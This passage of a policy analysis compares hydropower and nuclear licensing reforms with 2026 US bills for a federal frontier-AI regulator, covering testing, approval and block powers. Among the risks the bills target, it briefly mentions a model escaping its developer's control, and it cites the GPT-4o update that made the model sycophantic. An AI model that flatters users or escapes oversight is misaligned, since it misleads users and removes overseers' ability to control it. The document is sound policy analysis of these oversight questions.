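In 2005, Congress made it easier to challenge the binding conditions that federal agencies want to impose on licenses. Under the Energy Policy Act, parties can ask for a hearing on disputed facts and propose alternative conditions. The integrated timetable in FERC's *Processes for Hydropower Licenses* allows 30 days for proposing alternatives. Some applicants interviewed for GAO's *Hydropower Relicensing* (2010), which examines the act, thought these changes had made participants "more responsible and disciplined". The compromise seems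 reasonable, since an agency keeps its power to protect fish but has to defend its facts and consider cheaper ways to protect them.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Most of the Commission's recent changes concern dams that already have a licence. In November 2025 it asked whether owners could do some minor work under blanket permission instead of applying each time (Reid 2025, *FERC Requests Information On Streamlining Post-Licensing Hydropower Approvals*). The comment period closed in February 2026.

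That month the Commission also adopted five exemptions from detailed environmental review that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, already used for things like transmission equipment and buildings (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Action to Streamline its Environmental Review of Hydropower Projects*, 2026). In July it added two more, for recreation sites and for public areas that disturb no more than about ten acres. A new rule also exempted ending a licence where doing so would barely disturb the ground or change the river's flow (Energy Global, *FERC fast-tracks reviews to accelerate actions at hydropower projects*, 2026). These changes could free some staff for licensing, but they don't shorten the wait for a water certificate or a species opinion.

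Congress has gone further by passing the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would generally limit environmental assessments to one year and fuller environmental impact statements to two. Opponents would have 150 days to sue, and a court that found a fault in the review would generally have to leave the approval in place while the agency corrected the fault. The Senate passed the bill by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November 2026, and the House then passed it by 249 to 176. On 4 December it was awaiting President Trump's signature, according to Mintz's *Washington Update* (2026).

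The deadlines for environmental review may not save much time on dams, because this stage took an average of 1.2 years out of a total of 6.6 in the laboratories' sample. Deadlines for the other agencies could matter more. National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026) reported that the version senators announced in September gave authorising agencies 90 to 120 days to act and amended the clean-water and endangered-species laws. But an agency that has to decide before a fish study is finished may refuse or impose stricter conditions to be safe.

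None of these reforms has had time to measurably change how long licensing takes. A separate Senate bill, the Hydropower Licensing Transparency Act, would require the Commission to report to Congress every year on the progress of licence cases that began at least three years earlier. The reports would cover the slow, unfinished cases that the laboratories' sample left out.

Faster licensing also won't necessarily produce more dams. The Commission has issued 70 original licences for new hydropower facilities since the 2013 fiscal year. Turpin reported that only 11 have led to working projects, with one more under construction. Seventeen licences have ended, and the holders of the other 41 haven't told the Commission whether or when they will build.

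## Environmental and safety review of nuclear reactors

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has to weigh electricity generation against the protection of fish. In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed American nuclear reactors, was still trying to avoid that sort of judgement. It checked whether a reactor might release dangerous radiation but left most other environmental harm to other authorities, until a court ruled out this practice in 1971. The AEC also promoted nuclear power while regulating it, until Congress ended that arrangement in 1974. Britain is now reconsidering how many factors a nuclear safety regulator should weigh and how closely it should be tied to the government's plans for more reactors.

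### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took full effect on 1 January 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Under the Atomic Energy Commission's (AEC's) rules for complying with NEPA, the applicant wrote an environmental report and AEC staff wrote a separate statement. Both documents went with the application to the board that held the licensing hearing, but it didn't have to consider them unless someone at the hearing raised an environmental issue.

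Other rules limited environmental review further. Nobody could raise any environmental issue except radiation in hearings that the AEC had announced before 4 March 1971. If another authority certified that a plant met its standards, for example on water quality, the board couldn't weigh that effect for itself. Where the AEC had issued a construction permit before the Act applied, it put off environmental questions until the finished plant needed an operating licence.

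Opponents of a plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, challenged these rules and won. Judge J. Skelly Wright of the D.C. Circuit held in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1971) that courts could make agencies follow the Act's procedures. The AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for the parties to raise environmental harm, because protecting the environment was now part of its job.

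Wright most harshly criticised the AEC's reliance on other authorities, which he called a "total abdication of responsibility". The Act required the AEC to weigh each project's benefits against its environmental harm, and another authority's certificate didn't do that. A water authority, for example, decides how much heat a plant may discharge without considering whether the electricity justifies it. A plant's warm water, power lines and effect on the shoreline might also each meet some authority's limit but together do more harm than the plant is worth. As with the conditions on a hydropower dam, nobody would have been responsible for assessing the combined harm.

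The court also rejected the plan to delay the review until the operating licence stage. By then the owner has poured the concrete, and moving a cooling pipe costs far more than changing the design would have before construction, so a late review can rarely change much.

The Calvert Cliffs ruling required the AEC to write new rules and assess what Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* (1971) called the "conventional" environmental consequences of each plant. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as a warning to every other federal agency. According to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*, the AEC stopped licensing nuclear plants for eighteen months while it changed its rules. The pause happened mostly because the AEC's first rules were wrong, so it is a poor measure of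 how much time environmental review adds to licensing.

The ruling obliged the AEC to weigh environmental harm but let it decide that the harm was worth accepting, and Calvert Cliffs still got its operating licence in 1974. Congress reversed part of the ruling in the Clean Water Act of 1972, which stops a licensing agency from using NEPA to second-guess the discharge limits that water authorities set.

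### How far the review has to reach

Running a nuclear reactor requires mining uranium and storing spent fuel. If a licensing agency must weigh wider effects like these, it needs to know how far its review should extend.

On 29 May 2025, the Supreme Court set a fairly tight limit on the scope of environmental review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned an 88-mile freight railway that would carry oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had blocked the railway because the federal transport board that approved it hadn't adequately studied the extra drilling at one end and refining at the other. The justices reversed that decision by eight votes to none, as Buffa, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) explain in *US Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of Review Under NEPA*. The board approves railways and has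 no power over oil wells or refineries.

Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* adds that courts must defer to an agency's choices about what to study, and that a flaw in the study doesn't always invalidate the approval. Greenberg Traurig's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision Limits NEPA Review Scope* reports that the justices called NEPA a "purely procedural statute".

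The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* nearly declares the modern era of NEPA law over, though it acknowledges that the Supreme Court had never ruled for a NEPA challenger. The change is probably smaller for reactors. The licensing agency must still consider the heat from a plant's cooling water, because that heat is an effect of the plant itself. But an opponent who thinks the agency considered it badly now has a weaker case.

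Britain's Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier. In *Finch*, a case about an onshore oil well, it held that the environmental assessment had to cover the emissions from later burning the oil. Developers of British reactors fear that they will have to assess everything from foreign uranium mines to waste disposal.

The American limit is easier to administer, but it works only if someone else reviews what the agency leaves out. A similar limit in AI would let whoever approves a frontier model ignore a homework chatbot that another company later builds on it. This would leave a serious gap unless an education authority reviewed the chatbot.

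### Why Congress split the AEC

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage a nuclear industry and to protect the public from it. By the early 1970s, few people outside the industry trusted the AEC to do both. Hearings that began in 1972 showed that some of the AEC's own experts had doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. The agency had played down those doubts.

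The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, while research and development went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. Distrust was one motive for the split. Another was that, after the oil crisis of 1973, the government wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy, and a safety regulator would not have belonged in it.

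The early evidence on the split was discouraging. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, a presidential commission chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived in the NRC. This isn't very surprising, since the NRC had inherited the AEC's staff, rules and licensed plants, and a new name and statute don't quickly change what inspectors consider normal.

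Later research is more favourable to separation in general. In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), the policy scholar Christopher Carrigan found that American agencies that combine regulation with other work tend to perform worse than those that only regulate, though he warned that splitting an agency can disrupt useful coordination. Japan's experience is consistent with his general finding. Until the Fukushima disaster of 2011, its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan then set up an independent regulator.

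None of this shows how much safer the 1974 split made American reactors. Serious accidents are too rare to compare their rates before and after the split, and the NRC tightened its rules substantially after Three Mile Island, as the AEC might also have done. The case for the split rests more on incentives. An agency responsible for both the number of reactors and their safety will be tempted to accept a weak safety argument when construction is behind schedule, much as an AI company may be when a launch date is close.

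### From two licences to one

The NRC inherited a two-step licensing process. A company got a construction permit for a preliminary design, built the plant, then applied for an operating licence. This let engineers finish the design during construction, but the owner could spend billions on a plant and then not be allowed to run it. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was finished in 1986 but did not get its full-power licence until 1990, largely because neighbouring Massachusetts refused to take part in emergency planning.

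In 1989 the NRC created a *combined licence*, which covers construction and operation, and Congress confirmed it in 1992. A company can settle most environmental questions about a location early through a site permit, while a reactor manufacturer gets its design certified separately. The combined licence then brings together the site permit and the certified design. The NRC holds the main hearing before construction and later checks that the company has built what it promised.

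Georgia's Vogtle 3 was the first American reactor to go all the way through this process.

| Step at Vogtle 3 | Dates | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Early site permit | August 2006 to August 2009 | 3 years |
| Combined licence | March 2008 to February 2012 | 3 years 10 months |
| Construction, until the NRC allowed fuel loading | February 2012 to August 2022 | 10 years 6 months |
| Fuel loading and start-up | August 2022 to July 2023 | 1 year |

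The first two steps overlapped, so the whole project took about 17 years, including five and a half before the combined licence. The NRC also had to wait for the reactor's manufacturer, Westinghouse, to finish revising the design. It certified the revised design in December 2011 and issued the licence less than two months later.

The combined licence worked as intended, because the finished plant never faced a second full licensing fight, but it moved some of the trouble into the construction period. The owner had promised to build a specific design and needed well over a hundred licence amendments when the builders found reasons to depart from it. Contractors' mistakes and Westinghouse's bankruptcy in 2017 delayed the project more than licensing did.

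On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to adopt rules requiring it to decide within 18 months on a new reactor and within 12 months on the continued operation of an existing one. At Vogtle, an 18-month limit would have cut 28 months from the combined licence review, or about 14% of the project's 17 years, if the design had been ready. Otherwise, the NRC would have had to refuse the licence or approve an unfinished design.

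The order also directed the NRC to consider nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. This brings part of the case for promoting nuclear power back into the safety decision, although the NRC, unlike the AEC, still isn't responsible for getting reactors built.

### Britain's joint design assessment

In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites and judges safety. In England, the Environment Agency controls radioactive waste and discharges. A new power station also needs planning consent from a minister. Separately, a minister must decide that the benefits of this use of radiation outweigh the harm to health, which is called *justification*. The safety regulator therefore doesn't have to make the overall judgement that the *Calvert Cliffs* court demanded of the AEC.

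ONR and the Environment Agency can examine a reactor design in parallel before anyone chooses a site. Fingleton (2025) describes this voluntary *Generic Design Assessment* in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the final report of a taskforce appointed by the prime minister. The assessment has three steps: an initial stage, an assessment of the fundamentals, and a detailed assessment. Each regulator then issues its own verdict on the design, so a company can learn that a filter or cooling system is unacceptable before building it. The process has taken about three to four years, and the regulators plan to cut that to two, according to UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027*.

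This resembles Britain's combined review of drug trials, but the shared part ends sooner. Once a company picks a site, it applies separately for its site licence, environmental permits and planning consent.

### Evidence of duplicated and conflicting demands

John Fingleton, an economist who once ran Britain's competition regulator, led the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce. It concluded that a single project faces too many regulators, with nobody in charge of them, and that their demands sometimes become mutually exclusive. It supported its criticisms of the system with a series of cases, including these:

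| Case | What happened | Reported delay or cost | Would a lead regulator have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winfrith, a closed reactor site | After a change of regulators, the site lost approval for its asbestos plan and needed a licence that its contractor already had | 12 months and £8.5 million | Probably |
| Sizewell C, habitats | A minister and the Environment Agency assessed many of the same protected sites from the same studies | No figure | Only if the law let one rely on the other |
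| Hinkley Point C, temporary combustion plant | The Environment Agency took two and a half years over a permit it had expected to issue within six months | About two years | Probably not, since one agency was slow |
| Hinkley Point C, groundwater | The permit took ten months to settle, so the contractor had to redesign the excavation | Three months and about £60 million | Perhaps, by settling the argument sooner |
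| Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, fuel pool | ONR inspectors challenged a standard feature of the design, then accepted it | No figure | No, since the dispute was within ONR's own remit |

Only the first two cases clearly involve duplication between regulators, and only the Winfrith case includes a figure for it. The others are better evidence that individual regulators can be slow or too cautious. The claim about mutually exclusive demands has no named example.

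Even the figures need some care. Fingleton explains that the report doesn't directly cite its supporting evidence, partly so that people would speak openly. That is a fair reason, but readers can't check whether, for example, the contractor was partly to blame for the three months at Hinkley. The taskforce also chose its cases, whereas the national laboratories that studied hydropower licensing drew a random sample. £60 million is about 0.3% of Hinkley's original £18 billion budget, so duplication could explain much of the overrun only if there were many such problems.

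Testimony can also mislead about who is causing a delay. One company told the taskforce that it had avoided modular manufacturing partly because the regulator wouldn't have liked it, but the regulator said nobody had asked. A lead regulator would help with this only if companies were willing to ask.

The most expensive environmental example involves disproportionate spending rather than duplication. Hinkley has spent £700 million on protecting fish. According to modelling by its owner, EDF, the measures would save 528 twaite shad a year, or possibly fewer than 100, and about one salmon every twelve years. Some environmental groups told the taskforce that nobody can put a price on a species, and others blamed high costs on developers who plan too little for wildlife. EDF has an interest in a low estimate, but the true figures would have to be many times higher for the measures to look like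 good value.

### A commission or a lead regulator

The taskforce proposed a Commission for Nuclear Regulation, with five full-time members, to give final approval to major decisions on safety, security, environment and planning. ONR and the Environment Agency would keep their staff and daily work, but difficult disputes would go to the Commission, which could hold public hearings. Until Parliament created the Commission, ONR would act as lead regulator by default.

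The chief nuclear inspector, who runs ONR, would chair the Commission and so would normally preside over disputes between ONR and the Environment Agency, such as a disagreement about a cooling system. The taskforce would have a deputy chief inspector take over in cases of conflict, but a deputy may not seem much more neutral to the Environment Agency, so the independent members would matter a great deal. The NSA director's role in AI review raises a similar but more serious problem, because the director both sets and applies the threshold for reviewing models.

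The taskforce cited the NRC as a successful example of a commission, but the Kemeny investigation recommended replacing the NRC's five-member commission with a single administrator. Members of a commission can correct one another's mistakes, but sharing authority can also leave nobody clearly responsible.

The taskforce also considered moving the Environment Agency's control of radioactive substances to ONR. Critics replied that the overlap between these two regulators causes less trouble than overlaps elsewhere, that the move would disrupt the agency, and that its pollution and wildlife staff would lose contact with nuclear sites. The taskforce settled for giving ONR the same powers as the agency and letting the two agree who leads at each site. This seems an odd way to pursue the taskforce's aim of one regulator per hazard, since on paper it creates a new overlap.

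Bolt (2026), of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, argued in *Regulations & Accidents* that cutting the rules would make the industry more dangerous. The taskforce insists that it doesn't want to weaken safety, and merging two identical habitats assessments wouldn't do so. But the Commission would also have a duty to promote speed and cost-effectiveness, which is closer to the AEC's old mandate. The taskforce was aware of the danger and declined to recommend moving ONR under the energy department, partly because some people feared that reporting to a department that promotes nuclear power could compromise the regulator's independence.

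Regulators have good reason to consider speed. The taskforce estimates that one Hinkley reactor could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, so each year of needless delay does harm that a regulator thinking only about accidents will miss. But climate, growth and national security favour approving nearly every reactor, while the safety evidence differs from one to the next. If inspectors count the same large benefit every time, it may outweigh the safety evidence, which they are best qualified to judge. It would be safer for ministers to set the acceptable level of risk in advance, as the taskforce also proposed, and for inspectors to apply it.

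### What Britain had done by late 2026

The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations. In *Building our nuclear nation*, published on 13 March 2026, it promised to carry them out by the end of 2027 if Parliament had time. The Commission it described would settle matters on which the regulators can't agree, which sounds narrower than a body that signs off every major decision. The government also promised a law allowing ONR to consider growth, climate and national security.

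The lead-regulator model began that month. ONR is now the single point of contact for developers on major projects, but it still cannot overrule the Environment Agency. *Reforming nuclear regulation* (Innovation News Network, 2026), which carried ONR's own account, reports that six regulators take part and that their heads had already met and chosen some priority projects. In September ONR was still working to demonstrate the model's benefits on real projects.

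The Commission needs an act of Parliament. Stephenson Harwood's *King’s Speech* (2026) reported that the government had announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May. The energy minister Shanks (2026) said in *Nuclear Power*, a written answer on 11 June, that the government would introduce the bill "when Parliamentary time allows".

Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Some of the government's clarifications, including its definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. The regulators had moved faster on the changes they could make alone. According to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), the Environment Agency had put its nuclear strategy and regulation under one leadership,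 but warned that it needed enough nuclear experts to carry out the reforms alongside its existing work. A lead regulator can draw attention to late permits, but the Environment Agency still needs staff to write them.

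## Bills in Congress for a federal AI regulator

No US statute requires a federal body to test frontier AI models or gives one a clear power to stop a release. Congress therefore has to start at an earlier stage than Britain, whose planned nuclear commission would settle disputes between existing regulators. By 4 December 2026, members had put forward three main proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy.

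*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the three proposals have a similar structure. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who does the testing, and on whether a developer needs permission to release a model or can release it unless somebody objects.

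A 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office proposed that one independent body license both general-purpose models such as GPT-4 and models for high-risk uses such as face recognition. The 2026 proposals concentrate on the most advanced models, so they would probably not cover a crude face-recognition system, even one that often misidentified people.

### The state laws underneath

A federal law would add to state laws that require companies to disclose information but not to get approval. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit from 2028, as Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, explains in *United States*. Companies have 15 days to report an incident in California and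 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the California and New York laws, which address catastrophic risk, define it as requiring the deaths, serious injuries or property damage to come from a single incident. A chatbot that harmed a few users a week would not meet that definition, no matter how long the harm continued.

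The Illinois audit checks a company's compliance with its own promises, so a company that promised little and kept its word would do well.

Industry had hoped a federal law would override state laws. As introduced in July, FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that keeps state laws that protect people more than the federal one does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). MONITOR and SAFE also leave stronger state laws in place. CCIA, whose members are technology companies, estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own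 assumptions about how much faster adoption would be.

### Who would test and who could block

FRONTIER sorts developers by size. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter from amuse on X, describes the July version. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an outsider audit their compliance every year. Very large ones, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, would also have to hire an *independent verification organisation*, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. The assessor would judge whether the framework was good enough to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, including when the company used the model internally, which is much harder than judging whether the company followed the framework.

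FRONTIER doesn't make developers wait for permission. But if a company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict its work, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critical commentary on the bill, notes that these orders would cover models a company uses only internally. The company could appeal within the government, but courts would have limited power to review a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds.

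Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed verifiers, supports the bill but wants it to give the government milder powers as well. As introduced, the bill gives officials too few options between reading a worrying report and declaring an emergency. An official who can only shut a model down will hesitate to act on a fault that deserves a warning and a deadline.

MONITOR, which Schiff announced on 3 December, would require approval before release. Verification organisations would do the testing and a separate body would decide on approval, as in the federal scheme for cloud services. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If so, formalising it would be an improvement, because a developer could read the statute and ask a court to enforce it.

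SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could also limit how fast a company's models gained capabilities and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills.

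| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests or assesses | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What a developer needs before release | A published framework, but no permission | Approval | A model that meets government standards |
| When the government can block | Imminent catastrophic risk | By withholding approval | If the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
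| Sponsors | Democratic; the Republican who co-led the July version is not formally on the revision | Democratic | Two Democrats and one Republican |

If the regulator is short of staff or can't decide, FRONTIER lets the developer release the model, while MONITOR blocks the release unless a deadline allows it.

### A model that passes its cyber tests

Suppose a very large developer finishes a model that is poor at breaking into networks, gives no useful help with weapons and stays within its permissions. The model is also excellent at bookkeeping, and the company's economists expect it to eliminate 400,000 jobs in two years.

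Under FRONTIER, the verifier would examine catastrophic risk. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026), explaining the June draft that the bill grew from, listed cybersecurity, biosecurity, help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. That draft was broader than the state laws in one respect, because it didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. But the harm still had to be death, serious injury or property damage, so the prospect of job losses wouldn't stop a model from going on sale.

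Under MONITOR, the developer would have to apply for approval and wait. The regulator would approve the model if it looked only for the kinds of danger that the verifiers test for. But it would have more leverage than under FRONTIER. An official worried about 400,000 bookkeepers' jobs, or about how their senators would react, could ask for another round of tests, and the developer might offer a slower launch to get approval. This would be a bad way to make employment policy, because nobody would have to give reasons for it.

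Under SAFE, the government's own evaluators would work on site and would probably notice how good the model was at office work, but they would still have to apply safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could call mass unemployment "unacceptably dangerous", but the company would surely argue that Congress meant something else. SAFE would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This wouldn't help the bookkeepers, who would lose their jobs because the model worked as intended. A limit on capability growth might delay such a model, but its purpose would be to keep people in control of AI development.

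The model would very likely reach the market under all three. The proposal most likely to change the discussion is Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, a framework that she has not introduced as a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that it would require a charter to operate, federal approval of high-risk systems, and board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate. The union representative would hear about the 400,000 jobs before the launch but would have only one vote on the board.

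Congress separated AI safety from employment before it had created any regulator. The 269-page June draft, the Great American AI Act, covered workforce programmes and teacher training as well as frontier safety. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that its drafters split it into 11 bills by subject because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as FRONTIER. The split was a sensible way to get a bill moving, but it leaves the committee that writes the approval rules with no particular reason to consider jobs.

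### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation of his own. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists its main parts:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent safety tests, with government power to block an unsafe model
- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
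- possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help develop a stronger one
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before taking its models further.

The plan comes closest to SAFE, which also covers internal use and the speed of development. Amodei opposes a general pause, calling it infeasible and undesirable. Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down isn't enough.

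David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term usually describes a regulator that has come to serve the industry it is meant to control. Here Sacks is accusing the leading companies of wanting rules that their competitors can't meet.

In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could have blocked a model only if there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington to block the model, and no other agency could have suspended it. Anthropic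 had lost two models to a ninety-minute directive in June, so it had obvious reasons to want a judge involved, some of them reasonable. But Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthropic then said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

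This episode doesn't fit Sacks's accusation very well. When Anthropic wrote a bill in private, it asked for weaker controls on its own models, but a company seeking regulatory capture through strict rules would ask for stronger ones. The size thresholds in Anthropic's framework don't fit the accusation well either. The framework would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly income from AI passed $500 million or its yearly AI research budget passed $1 billion, so start-ups would be exempt.

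Developers of open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are the competitors with more to fear. Their models are cheaper and only a few months behind. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are also vulnerable to these rivals. Some rules would hurt the rivals far more. For example, some lawmakers want certain companies to keep a "kill switch". Anthropic could comply easily because it runs its own models, but open-weight developers can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded.

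The waiting period is a better test of sincerity. It would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, and Amodei says Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Still, waiting hurts a leading company much less when its competitors must wait too, so Anthropic could want the rule for its own benefit as well as everyone else's.

### The case for one approving body

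A law that made approval depend on test results would tie the Commerce Department's power over models to testers' findings. That link was apparently missing when the department suspended Anthropic's models in June. The law would also make one body answerable for the outcome, so if that body approved a model that then shut down a hospital network, it couldn't say that another agency had been in charge.

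Without a single regulator, Congress could easily divide oversight among several agencies. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review models before release. If Congress passed both proposals along with MONITOR, a developer might need a licence from Commerce, a review by the NSA and a shutdown plan for Homeland Security. There would still be gaps, because Lieu's bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach, which came to light two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model.

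The strongest argument for approval is that if it depended on good evidence about dangerous abilities, companies would have a strong reason to pay for the research that produces that evidence. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), define *approval regulation* as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Drug companies run large trials mainly because they can't sell the drug otherwise. A disclosure law like California's doesn't create the same incentive, because a company that tests less has less to disclose.

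The shortage of experts also favours a single regulator, though only in part. Gottheimer says outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Few people can judge whether a model could help make a pathogen, and spreading them over five agencies would leave each one short of expertise. But a new regulator would have to hire these people from the companies it regulates, and some of them would expect to go back.

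### Why AI is a poor fit for drug approval

Carpenter and Ezell thought that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. They gave four main reasons.

An AI model is harder to define for a licence than a drug, which is a fixed substance at a stated dose for a stated illness. A model changes with every update, and its behaviour depends on the tools and instructions that other companies add. If a licence covered one exact version, OpenAI would have needed a new licence for the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, but also for dozens of harmless updates. If it covered every later version, approval of the earlier GPT-4o would have covered the sycophantic one.

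The harms are also very uncertain. A drug trial can estimate how many patients in a thousand will have a bad reaction, but nobody can give a similar figure for the chance that a model will escape its developer's control, and it isn't clear what experiment could produce one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found the same difficulty in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, whose evaluations of severe risks and outside audits depend on methods that don't yet exist. A regulator that had to approve models before it had good tests would be basing its approvals on guesswork.

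A stolen or copied AI model can harm people who have never used it, whereas a bad drug mostly harms the people who take it. Several organisations can also be involved in a single AI system. One company might train the model, another adapt it, a third host it and a school switch it on, so an approval that applies only to the first company doesn't cover what the others do.

These objections apply more to a particular design than to approval in general, and Carpenter and Ezell expected better testing methods and experience with other rules to help. The 2026 proposals address some of them. SAFE would require testing before internal deployment, when thieves or the model itself would have had little chance to spread it. FRONTIER avoids writing any one test into law, and Fathom argues that competing verifiers would improve their methods faster than legislators could. The proposals don't settle what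 counts as a new product. A regulator could require fresh approval when a model gained a listed ability or access to new tools, and require only a notice for other updates, but an update that made a model more sycophantic would then need only a notice.

Trahan's office separately argues that the federal government shouldn't be a "single point of failure". Under the June draft, private verifiers would do the assessments, and state attorneys general could receive the confidential results and help with enforcement. More enforcers would help if the federal ones were captured or slow. But if a developer that failed with one verifier could hire another, approval from either would be enough, and harmful models would get through more often than with a single reviewer. The Commerce Department could revoke a bad verifier's licence, but probably only after something had gone wrong.

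There may also be too few verifiers. The amuse on X newsletter warns of a system in which only three firms are qualified, every appointment takes nine months and rejected developers never learn why. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office study the market's capacity and independence each year, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

### Deadlines and queues

The Gottheimer bill is unusually clear about what happens if a review is late. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model's cyber and weapons abilities, and could get 30 more. A developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model anyway if the government missed its deadline.

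Suppose developers submit two models a month, about the recent rate, and the reviewers can handle only 1.5. Under the Gottheimer rule, a quarter of the models would be released without a finished review. Without the rule, the queue would grow by half a model a month. After a year, six models would be waiting, and a new one would wait four months. The rule gives the better outcome if nearly all models are harmless, but it also rewards the developer of a dangerous model for submitting it in a busy month.

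SAFE has a different timing problem, because its emergency power would begin almost at once but most of its other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If it passed in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model without the new evaluations meant to show which models to halt. That would be uncomfortably like June 2026, although the sponsors say the power is for a "serious and immediate danger" and promise due process. Their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also asks for further comments on the text.

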